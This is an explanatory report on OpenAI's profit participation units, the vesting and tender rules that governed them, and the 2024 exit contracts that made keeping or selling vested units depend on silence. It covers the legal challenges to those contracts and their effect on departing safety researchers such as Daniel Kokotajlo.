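# OpenAI's Profit Participation Units and the decisions of departing staff

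## What was a Profit Participation Unit, and how could staff turn it into money?

A Profit Participation Unit (PPU, or unit) was a right to a capped share of OpenAI's future profits, without a vote. OpenAI paid much of its staff's compensation in units from 2019 until October 2025, when a restructuring converted them into ordinary stock. The people who know most about the risks of a leading AI company's systems are mostly its employees, and OpenAI decided whether and when its employees could sell much of what they owned.

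### The capped-profit structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it announced that it had set up a company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it would need for computing power and staff (OpenAI, 2019). Employees would receive something like startup equity, but both they and investors could earn only up to a limit agreed in advance. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set a lower limit for later investors.

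Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the design in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023). He said he would have preferred a pure nonprofit, but the data centres that train large neural networks cost too much. Once OpenAI had paid investors and employees what it owed them, he said, it would become a nonprofit again.

From the start, every employee signed an agreement that put OpenAI's charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The April 2023 agreement of Aestas (2023), the company through which staff held their units, has a blunter warning on its cover: the company "may never make a profit", has no obligation to make one, and may put all of its cash flow into research without owing the holders anything. Even if OpenAI had made a profit, it could have paid nothing on the units for as long as it chose to reinvest.

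### How a unit differed from a share

An ordinary share is a piece of the company, usually with a vote and a claim on the proceeds if someone buys the business. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, which the employee must pay to use the option. Restricted stock units, the usual form of equity at large technology companies, are promises of shares that the employer gives employees for free as they complete a set period of service.

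Units looked most like restricted stock, since they cost the employee nothing and vested over four years, but they gave the holder a claim on profits rather than part ownership of the company. In *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, Raines illustrates the difference with Uber, which listed on the stock market without ever having turned a profit. Its shareholders could still sell because they owned part of a business that other people wanted. If a company never makes a profit, its units pay nothing, and a holder can get money only by finding a buyer who expects future profits. When Raines was writing in 2024, OpenAI was reportedly on course to lose as much as $5 billion that year.

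Investors did buy units from staff, and according to the compensation website Levels.fyi, which Raines quotes, OpenAI used the latest price they had paid to set the dollar value of the units in its job offers. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars*, published in June 2024, reports former employees saying that with every grant they had to send the US tax authority a document putting its fair market value at $0. That figure is understandable, since a claim on profits not yet made would pay out nothing on the day of the grant. But it left a unit with no settled value other than the price the next buyer would pay.

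### Aestas and the vesting schedule

Employees and former employees owned units in Aestas Management Company, LLC, which owned Aestas, LLC, which held a stake in a holding company further up the OpenAI group. The Wikimedia contributor Domdomegg worked out this structure from court filings and company emails in *OpenAI corporate structure*. The letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned also refers to the leaver's "units in Aestas Management Company, LLC". Owning units through two companies made little practical difference to the holder, because most of the rules in Aestas, LLC's agreement applied on what the lawyers called a "Look Through Basis", as if each employee were a member of that company.

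Another OpenAI company, OpenAI GP, LLC, managed Aestas. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the April 2023 agreement for OpenAI GP. He also signed for the members, through a power of attorney that OpenAI GP held.

Section 7.5(b) of that agreement contains the standard vesting schedule, the timetable on which a grant became the employee's own:

- nothing during the first year after the grant
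- 25% on the first anniversary
- the remaining 75% in equal monthly instalments over the second, third and fourth years

The company could agree a different vesting schedule with anyone. Each later grant counted as a separate interest and vested on its own schedule, so a long-serving employee could have one grant fully vested and another still in its first year, when nothing vested. Vesting stopped on the last day of employment, and anything still unvested lapsed.

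People often attribute two other terms to the units, a tenfold cap on their growth and a two-year wait before sale, but these come from Levels.fyi, not the contract. Section 7, which governs vesting and sale, contains neither. The evidence for the cap is thin. National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) gives it as "10×" without a citation, relies on Levels.fyi for its general account of the units, and acknowledges that OpenAI has not made the specific caps public. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* reports that investors' returns were capped at 100 times in the first round and at whatever each investor could negotiate after that, with Altman putting the cap at "single digits now" in 2021. A tenfold limit for staff would be close to that, but the post leaves unresolved how employee equity fitted in, and it would be a mistake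 to treat ten as a contractual number.

The two-year wait has better support, at least for later sales. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reported it as a condition of the December 2024 sale. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported it for the autumn 2025 sale. It is less certain whether OpenAI applied it in the earlier rounds.

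Suppose an engineer joins with $2 million in units and resigns after 30 months. A quarter of the grant, $500,000, vested at the first anniversary. The other $1.5 million vests over the next 36 months at about $41,700 a month, and 18 months of that vesting adds $750,000. The engineer keeps 62.5% of the grant, worth $1.25 million at the original price, and loses the unvested $750,000. If the tenfold figure is right and applies to the value at grant, the units kept can pay at most $12.5 million, compared with $20 million for the whole grant.

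None of the $1.25 million can be sold that day. The grant is old enough to clear a two-year wait, but there is no market to take it to, and under section 7.4 leaving does not entitle anyone to a payout. (Keeping the vested units at all depended on signing a release of legal claims within 60 days, since the company could otherwise cancel them.)

### Why holders could not simply sell

Under section 7.2, a member could not transfer any part of an interest, directly or indirectly, without the company's prior consent. The seller also had to pay the company's reasonable legal costs and supply either a lawyer's opinion that the sale would break none of a long list of rules, or enough information for the company's own lawyers to reach that opinion. A transfer took effect at the end of the company's financial year unless all the parties chose another date. A sale that did not meet these requirements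 was void. Pledging units as security for a loan also required documentation that satisfied the company.

Some of these restrictions were ordinary legal caution for a private company. Section 7.1 barred transfers that would leave Aestas with more than 2,000 holders of record. Above that number, US securities law may require a private company to register and publish accounts much as a listed company does. The section also barred anything resembling trade on a secondary market, which could have changed how the partnership was taxed.

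Those reasons do not explain why section 7.9 is so broad. The section covers tender offers, which are organised sales where staff sell units to chosen buyers at a set price. Fully vested units "may be eligible" for such a sale. OpenAI, as the manager, decided when to hold a tender, what the price was, how many units people could sell, who could buy and which holders could take part. The section does not require OpenAI to hold any tenders, or to treat holders in the same position alike.

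Staff who left also had less information than colleagues who stayed. Under the agreement, someone who left kept the economic rights in vested units but became an "Assignee", with no right to see the company's books. An assignee could demand only that an outside accounting firm check, once a year and at the assignee's expense, whether the company had paid the distributions it owed. The firm could report the answer but could not share the accounts. OpenAI could force a sale at any time under section 7.8, which let the company redeem an assignee's interest for cash at fair market value.

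### The tender rounds up to March 2024

OpenAI held three rounds in this period, which CNBC dated to mid-2021, April to June 2023, and November 2023 to March 2024. Someone who missed the first waited nearly two years for the next.

Jon Victor and Erin Woo of The Information reported that investors in the second round bought units at a price that valued OpenAI, which then had about 400 employees, at roughly $27 billion. The third round, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was in its final stages when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and it nearly collapsed. Three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected either no sale or a lower price. The board reinstated Altman within days, but the dispute, in which unit holders had no vote, left the sale in doubt for some weeks. In February 2024, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares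 at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the deal had gone through at the full price, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. Holders who sold did so at more than three times the previous year's valuation.

OpenAI offered former employees worse terms than current ones. CNBC drew on an internal OpenAI document, "Overview and Recap of OpenAI's Tender Process", which the company had circulated to calm worries about access to sales. Rounds for former staff typically came months after those for current staff. In at least two tenders, former staff could sell up to $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current staff. OpenAI had also held "donation rounds", in which current employees could give vested units to charity and get a tax benefit, and it told staff that future ones would probably be open only to active employees.

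If the price of a unit had tripled since the engineer in the example joined, the vested holding would be worth $3.75 million. Under the limits for former employees, the engineer could sell only a little over half of it in one round and would have to wait for another to sell more, with no guarantee that one would come. A colleague with the same vested holding who had stayed could sell it all at once.

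People who had left for a competitor were a third group. They sold outside the official tender, in what the document described as direct transactions with OpenAI or with investors it had approved. Goldman later said the older rules had penalised those who joined competitors. The penalty does not seem to have been a lower price, since an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been offered sales at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". That leaves unclear who counted as eligible, and it seems to conflict with exit papers, also seen by CNBC, which said that leavers could not join future tenders unless they signed.

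OpenAI said it separated the sales because the law required it to share certain information with every buyer and seller in the same tender. In past rounds, that had included detailed financial data and unannounced terms of its deals with Microsoft. Keeping such material from people at rival companies is a reasonable aim, and a separate sale is one way to do it. The case for treating other former employees differently was weaker. OpenAI wanted to avoid delaying the sale for current staff and to learn how much they would sell before it committed to terms for those who had left, which in effect gave current staff priority in selling.

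Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but would be far from the only private company to do so. Another lawyer, who asked not to be named, thought people who had joined competitors had a plausible legal claim over how OpenAI treated them, since California is hostile to agreements that restrain workers from changing employers.

Holders deciding whether to leave OpenAI, or whether to criticise it afterwards, had more reason to care about what it might do next than about what other companies usually did. In late May 2024 one former employee asked OpenAI in writing whether it would ever exclude anyone from a tender, and under what circumstances. He had received no answer when CNBC published its report. Later in June OpenAI changed the policy so that current and former staff could take part equally, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back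 controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported.

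## What did leavers have to sign, and how could they lose vested units?

An employee who resigned from OpenAI in early 2024 could lose vested units by refusing to sign a contract or by later breaking it. Kelsey Piper (2024) reported the contract on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Five days later the news site Vox, where Piper worked, published the paperwork and parts of the Aestas agreement that governed the units.

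### From resignation to signature

Section 4 of the Unit Grant Agreements, which applied from an employee's first grant, required anyone leaving with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. Section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement imposed the same condition. A release of claims is a promise not to sue over past events. Employers commonly ask departing staff for one, usually in exchange for severance pay.

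After a resignation, OpenAI sent a letter that confirmed the last day of work, restated the 60-day rule and declared the leaver a "Withdrawn Member" of Aestas. Under section 7.3, the company could remove members who no longer worked for OpenAI, but resignation alone did not remove them. OpenAI exercised that option in the letter, and this started the 60-day period.

The contract, headed "General Release", had a much shorter deadline. Paragraph 24 made it void if the employee did not sign within seven days. Someone who missed that deadline could still have had weeks left to deliver a release, but only if OpenAI reissued the document or accepted a different one.

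### What the General Release contained

Under paragraph 1, the employee would keep their vested units in return for signing. OpenAI offered no severance pay or anything else in exchange.

In paragraph 6, the employee gave up all legal claims against OpenAI arising from anything before the date of the agreement, including claims the employee did not yet know about. The paragraph lists claims about discrimination, unpaid wages, defamation, retaliation and whistleblowing. Although sweeping, this is still a release of past claims. Several later paragraphs have nothing to do with past claims.

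Paragraph 14 barred the leaver from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It had no end date and no exception for true statements. The protected group included OpenAI's officers, directors and equity holders, and OpenAI made no matching promise about the employee. A former researcher who published an accurate account of a safety failure could argue that it was meant to warn people and so was not calculated to harm anyone's reputation. That argument might well succeed, but the researcher could lose the units if it failed.

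The same paragraph barred leavers from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers and investors, among others. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* took this to prohibit any action that might damage the company's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the clause was meant only to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships. His reading fits the wording better, and the authors conceded that he might be right.

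Paragraph 10 required the leaver to keep the contract's terms secret "now and forever". The leaver could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant, a spouse or partner, parents and children, but was liable if any of them told someone else. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a violation. That reading is open to argument, because the paragraph covers only the "terms and monetary settlement amount". Still, according to a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, at least one former employee whom OpenAI had released from the non-disparagement promise asked the company for permission before mentioning it in public. This secrecy left current staff little chance of hearing about the contract from colleagues who had signed it. Many would have first seen it after resigning, with a week to decide.

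Employees who signed could also lose their units. If OpenAI established a breach, paragraph 11 entitled it to damages, legal costs and the return of anything the employee had received under the agreement, expressly including equity. The paragraph also refers to "non-competition" obligations "set forth in this Agreement", although the agreement contains none. The phrase may be left over from a template.

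The contract left leavers some ways to speak. They could exercise any rights that cannot legally be waived under the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. Under paragraphs 5 and 20, they could also file charges with government agencies, give them information and take part in their investigations, but they agreed to give up any money that might result. None of these exceptions gave them a general right to speak to journalists, outside researchers or the public.

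### A wider contract than staff had agreed to

Section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement describes a release of claims against Aestas and its other members, limited to matters relating to Aestas up to the date of withdrawal. Leavers instead received a contract with a different company, their employer OpenAI OpCo. That contract released claims across all of employment law and added lifelong restrictions on what they could say. An employee who had read the joining terms closely would have expected to give up the right to sue, but would have had no reason to expect a ban on criticism.

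OpenAI could point out that the same section required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". The section barred the company from using the release to take away a leaver's right to indemnification, certain distributions that it should already have paid, or claims about its conduct after the departure. None of these three limits concerns speech, so OpenAI could argue that it was free to add any other terms. But on that reading, the joining papers committed staff to accept whatever other terms the company chose when they left, and "vested" would have meant very little.

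A leaver could in principle have hired a lawyer to draft a plain release of claims and delivered it within the 60 days. But OpenAI might have refused it as unacceptable, and the leaver would then have been in a legal dispute with the units at stake.

### Cancellation, removal and buyout

If no release arrived in time, the Aestas agreement required cancellation, stating that the leaver's units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero". The leaver also had to pay back any distributions received since the withdrawal. After the first article appeared, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled the vested units of any current or former employee. If so, it had not applied the clause to people who refused to sign, such as the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

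The company could also cancel a removed member's vested units regardless of the release. Section 7.3(b)(2) let it remove a member if "Cause" existed, or if it decided in good faith that the person's continued full membership would be "materially adverse" to the interests of the company or its affiliates. Section 7.5(d) then let it cancel all of that person's units, vested or not, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the Company". It could do the same after removals on two other grounds.

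The published text is narrower than Vox's summary of the documents, which said the company could reduce the vested equity of any employee it terminated to zero. Dismissal alone falls under section 7.3(b)(1), which covers people who no longer work at OpenAI, and section 7.5(d) does not list that ground. The company would also have needed to find cause or material adversity. However, only part of the agreement is public, and the published pages do not define "Cause". Vox had reviewed hundreds of pages, and the unpublished ones may contain a wider clause.

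It is also unclear whether OpenAI could have used the "materially adverse" ground against someone who criticised it after leaving. Section 7.3(b) applies to members, and a leaver was by then only an assignee. But section 7.8 bound assignees to the terms that benefited the company, so a cautious leaver could not have ruled out that use.

Section 7.8(g) let the company buy out a former employee. This power looks milder because the company had to pay fair market value in cash, but the published pages do not include the method for calculating that value. Even at a fair price, a former employee could have lost out if the company chose the timing. Someone bought out at the 2023 tender price, for example, would have missed the much higher price of the next round.

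### Pressure to sign, and the threat of exclusion

Vox reviewed two cases in which the termination documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to go through them, and an OpenAI representative replied by email that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". A second employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

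That description of the Aestas agreement was incomplete. The agreement allowed 60 days, and OpenAI had written the seven-day limit into its own release. OpenAI could have granted either request without changing the joining papers. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Most of the former employees signed the release.

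One leaver who did not sign hired a lawyer and challenged the terms. OpenAI then sent new documents with a different threat. If he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale the company arranged. He would keep his units but have no way to sell them. Section 7.9 of the Aestas agreement gave OpenAI a basis for this threat because it let the company choose who took part in each tender.

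Being excluded from organised sales could cost a holder nearly as much as having their units cancelled. CNBC noted that OpenAI had no stock market listing in prospect and was too expensive for another company to acquire, so these sales were the only realistic way to get paid in the near term. Holders could not rely on being able to give their units away either. A signer who later worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that OpenAI had not allowed them to donate their units or give them to a colleague.

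The vested units of the engineer in the earlier example had risen to $3.75 million at the tender price. Cancellation would have wiped out the holding, while exclusion would have left the engineer with $3.75 million on paper, no way to spend it, and no date when that would change. An excluded holder would still have benefited if OpenAI had later paid out profits or listed its shares, but nobody deciding whether to sign in spring 2024 could have relied on that.

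As Vox pointed out, exclusion also let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. When Vox asked whether the company had used the tactic or planned to, a spokesperson said only that former employees got equal prices wherever they worked, and did not address people who had refused to sign.

### Would the terms have held up?

No court is known to have ruled on these clauses. A ruling was unlikely because paragraph 20 of the contract sent disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees. The signer who later worked at METR had received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. There are good reasons to think so, though some apply to only part of the contract.

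OpenAI's most basic problem was that it gave leavers little in return for a lifelong promise of silence. A promise is normally binding in contract only if the other side provides something of value, and in California a benefit counts only if the person was not already entitled to it. If the vested units already belonged to the employee, permission to keep them would not count as something of value.

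OpenAI could reply that staff had never owned the units unconditionally, because they had accepted from the start that they would keep them only if they signed a release. This argument is reasonable for the release of claims but much weaker for the secrecy and non-disparagement duties, which the published joining terms do not mention. To defend those duties, OpenAI would have had to rely on the words "form and substance acceptable to the Company", and a court or arbitrator might have been reluctant to let one side set the remaining terms years later.

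A related argument rests on section 206.5 of California's Labor Code, which prohibits employers from demanding a release before they pay wages that are due. California courts treat bonuses and profit-sharing as wages once a worker has earned them, but whether the rule covers a unit that might never pay anything is untested.

Another California statute, section 12964.5 of the Government Code, bars employers from using exit agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Any non-disparagement clause that restricts what they can reveal about working conditions must include a sentence preserving that right. OpenAI's paragraph 14 has no such sentence, and the secrecy paragraph makes an exception only for sexual harassment or abuse. The statute would have helped someone who wanted to report discrimination or fraud more than someone who thought OpenAI was being reckless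 in ways that broke no law, which was closer to the concern of many safety staff. The statute also requires employers to allow at least five business days for legal advice. OpenAI's deadline was probably lawful on this point, because seven calendar days usually include five business days.

In February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board ruled in *McLaren Macomb* that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. OpenAI's contract made an exception for rights under the National Labor Relations Act, which gave the company some defence. The act does not protect supervisors, so senior staff who managed others could not have relied on the ruling.

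The seven-day limit was legally weakest for workers aged 40 or over. Under the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, a waiver of age-discrimination claims in an ordinary exit agreement is valid only if the worker has at least 21 days to consider it and seven days to revoke it after signing. The employer must also provide something beyond what the worker is already owed. The release gave seven days to consider, set no revocation period and offered only units that had already vested. Unless OpenAI used a different version for older staff, their waiver of age-discrimination claims was almost certainly invalid. But they would have regained only the right to sue for age discrimination, because paragraph 18 kept the rest of the release in force if one provision was struck out.

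A leaver who found this argument persuasive could still sign, because testing it meant risking the units, paying half the cost of an arbitration and possibly paying OpenAI's legal fees.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's contracts. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July, and The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the letter public two weeks later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explained that an SEC rule prohibits companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency.

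KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, lists four alleged violations:

- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- secrecy about agreements that themselves broke securities law
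- a waiver of the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers

The General Release alone supports the allegation about whistleblower rewards better than the allegation about consent. Paragraph 5 expressly allows leavers to give information to any state or federal agency, which weakens the claim that they needed consent to do so, although the complaint also covered other employment agreements. But the paragraph also waives "any monetary or other recovery" when an agency pursues a claim on the employee's behalf, and the SEC pays successful whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. In September 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, another private company, over exit agreements that allowed staff to report to the agency but made them give up any award.

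In reply, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told The Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Removing them would not necessarily have settled the matter. In 2015, in its first case under the rule, the SEC penalised the contractor KBR even though KBR had agreed to change its wording.

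Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August asking for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time. Kohn had said in July that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC is not publicly known to have charged or penalised OpenAI over the contracts.

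## How did the terms affect Daniel Kokotajlo and other safety staff?

Equity can affect whether and when an employee who has lost faith in a company leaves, whether they sign the exit contract, and whether they speak afterwards. OpenAI's terms mostly affected signing and speaking. Leavers who signed kept all their vested units, so the contract made leaving expensive only for those who wanted to remain free to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo's case is the best documented because he refused to sign and publicly explained why.

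### Kokotajlo's resignation and refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job included forecasting AI progress. In an earlier job, he had predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human can, might arrive in 2050. By June 2024, according to a New York Times report, he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50% and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. In 2023, he had told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that not much changed.

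Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team in an email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". In a public statement that June, he wrote that he was certain, from the exit paperwork and his exchanges with the company, that he would lose his vested equity after 60 days if he refused to sign. He and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak up later was worth more to them than the equity. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

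He sounded less certain in forum comments that spring. "Idk whether the sacrifice was worth it," he wrote. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI but did not yet know what he would want to say, and the prospect of media attention scared him a little.

Another commenter asked whether Kokotajlo's freedom to speak would do more good than giving the money away. Someone replied that people who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably not lead AI safety organisations or work on AI policy. If potential colleagues and funders shared that view, signing would also have hurt his career. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and a promise never to criticise OpenAI would have been a serious handicap in that work.

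Even after refusing, Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had signed when he joined, he explained in the same comments, although he had taken on no new ones when he left. He could therefore call OpenAI reckless but not publish the internal evidence for it. In June he said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that this made it "tricky" to give details, Gazetteer SF reported.

### What the units were worth, and whether he kept them

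Kokotajlo told The New York Times that his vested units were worth roughly $1.7 million, while TIME put the figure at about $2 million. He said it was unclear how to value the units.

Kokotajlo also estimated that the units made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. In reply to a reader's question, he clarified that this was a share of their wealth with the units included. If the units were worth $1.7 million, the family had about $2 million with them and at most $300,000 without them. The holding was also below the $2 million limit that OpenAI had set for former employees in at least two tenders, so if he had signed, he might have been able to sell all of it in one round.

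Kokotajlo very probably kept his units. Altman said on 18 May that OpenAI would not take back vested equity from people who refused to sign, and a memo to former staff later that month confirmed that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo resigned in April, so his 60 days could not have run out before 31 May, and OpenAI had dropped the threat by then. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented him without charge, wrote for CNN in June that OpenAI had restored his equity.

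Kokotajlo could write of "the equity I gave up" while OpenAI maintained that it had never cancelled anyone's equity, because he had accepted the loss the company told him to expect and the company then changed course. Later descriptions are mostly careful about this. The New York Times wrote that he "was prepared to forfeit" the units, and the podcast 80,000 Hours introduced him as having risked giving them up.

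OpenAI's record of never cancelling units is weak evidence of restraint, because it had few occasions to cancel them. That May, thezvi collected posts by Piper in *OpenAI*. One post reported that a person close to the company knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign. That person may not have heard of every refusal, but refusals were clearly rare.

### Who signed and who refused

The contract required signers to keep its terms secret, so for several well-known leavers the evidence is indirect.

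| Leaver | Role at OpenAI | Exit contract |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Refused |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | Refused, by his own account |
| Beth Barnes | Researcher | Signed |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Had a mutual non-disparagement agreement, according to Piper |
| William Saunders | Research engineer | Unconfirmed, but probably signed |
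| Jan Leike | Co-head of superalignment | Unknown |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Policy and legal work | Unknown, but said he had no non-disparagement duty |

Vox reported that OpenAI threatened to exclude one departing employee from tender offers. That employee also declined the first contract he received, but he was probably not Kokotajlo, who said that OpenAI accepted his refusal and that he engaged Lessig only after Vox's reporting.

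Saunders worked on superalignment, OpenAI's project to control AI systems much smarter than people. He resigned on 15 February 2024 and announced it on a forum, where he summarised his work but did not say why he was leaving. When readers asked, he answered "no comment". They guessed that he had signed the General Release, which would have left him able to say little more. By early June, after OpenAI had said it would release most former employees from their promises, he was criticising the company by name in The New York Times. He said he had not signed up for an attitude of putting things out into the world and fixing them afterwards.

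Leike announced his departure in May by writing only "I resigned". The day after his last day at work, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This criticism does not show that he had refused the contract, because the release gave leavers seven days to sign and he may not yet have decided. His statement was also restrained. It praised his colleagues and did not mention Altman, who responded by thanking him and agreeing that OpenAI had more to do.

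O'Keefe, who left for the Institute for Law & AI, said publicly that he was "not under any non-disparagement obligations to OpenAI". His statement doesn't show whether he had refused to sign, negotiated a different contract or obtained a release.

Aschenbrenner's position was different because OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. He said the underlying reason was a memo on weak security that he had sent to the board, and that OpenAI told him he would have received a warning instead if he hadn't sent it.

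Aschenbrenner was just short of the date when his first equity would vest. By his account, OpenAI offered him that equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit documents, and he turned it down. Kokotajlo stood to lose equity he had already earned, whereas OpenAI was offering Aschenbrenner something it did not owe him. That is closer to an ordinary severance bargain and would have been much easier to defend in court. Still, Aschenbrenner might well have received the equity without signing anything if OpenAI had dismissed him a little later.

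### Why leavers said so little

In late May, OpenAI promised to release most former staff from the non-disparagement clause, which allows a rough test of how much the clause had silenced them. If the clause had been the main obstacle to speaking out, detailed accounts of safety problems should have followed.

Criticism became more open. Gizmodo described former employees speaking out that same week, and by January 2025 several had publicly criticized OpenAI's commitment to safety (Nolan, 2025). But they disclosed few new facts. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the Times report. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of its search engine Bing in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI staff believed the test used the unreleased model GPT-4.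 Microsoft replied that the tests had not used any OpenAI model.

Platformer suggested that the confidentiality agreements staff signed on joining might explain the lack of detail. This seems right. The exit contract restricted what departing staff could say about OpenAI, even using only public information, while the joining agreements covered what they had learned at the company. Removing the exit restriction let people give opinions, but the evidence behind those opinions often remained confidential.

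Barnes, who later founded the testing organisation METR, gave an account that fits this. She signed the General Release, but as far as she could recall, the risk of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. It had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her units, and she sold all of them in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. She wrote that the contract probably had some effect on her, but mainly because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who kept her agreements.

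In her view, the strongest pressures against criticism were confidentiality, the informal power of AI companies and researchers' wish to be neutral experts. For example, a company could become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. This is one signer's recollection, and she founded an organisation that needs access to AI companies, so she has more reason than most to value their goodwill. But those pressures would have existed even if OpenAI had never made units conditional on silence.

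Piper said that many of the former employees she spoke to feared Altman himself as well as losing their equity. Lessig, who by mid-June represented 15 former employees, told Gazetteer SF that all of them had worried about legal liability for speaking on matters of public importance, and that the worry had continued after Altman's promise. He believed that they were free to criticise the company, but was considering a lawsuit to establish that they were.

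Former staff may also stay silent because they agree with OpenAI or want to stay on good terms with it. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023, yet when he left he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Nolan reported in January 2025 that Sutskever had still not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. His agreement also bound OpenAI not to disparage him, so the company's general release of former staff, which excluded mutual agreements, did not cover it. His silence could have come from the contract, his stated confidence in the company or a preference for getting on with his next project.

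### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI. Former employees Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name, while four current and two other former employees signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Neither Sutskever nor Leike signed it.

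The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, and not to retaliate for such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit"
- to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism, in public as well as internally, as long as staff protect trade secrets
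- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The wording on vested benefits covers more than cancellation, because excluding someone from tender offers or forcing them to sell at a bad time also hinders a benefit. But the commitment would not protect unvested equity, so a company could still fire a critic shortly before their equity vests.

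Hilton wrote that in the agreements staff signed when they joined, OpenAI had also threatened to take away their vested units if it fired them for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. OpenAI had recently withdrawn that term, but he thought staff could still fear being fired or sued.

The fourth commitment drew the most opposition. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that product teams would respond by keeping them out of sensitive discussions. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with that prediction. She said colleagues had sought her ethical views on launches, even though they knew she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is better evidence about staff who object internally than about staff who publish secrets. The signatories argued that ordinary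 whistleblower laws mainly protect reports of illegal conduct, and that many of the risks they had in mind were not yet regulated. They also accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel where one existed.

### Whether the money kept people from leaving

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, August 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated exit. The estimate is one former employee's count and depends on whom he included as safety staff.

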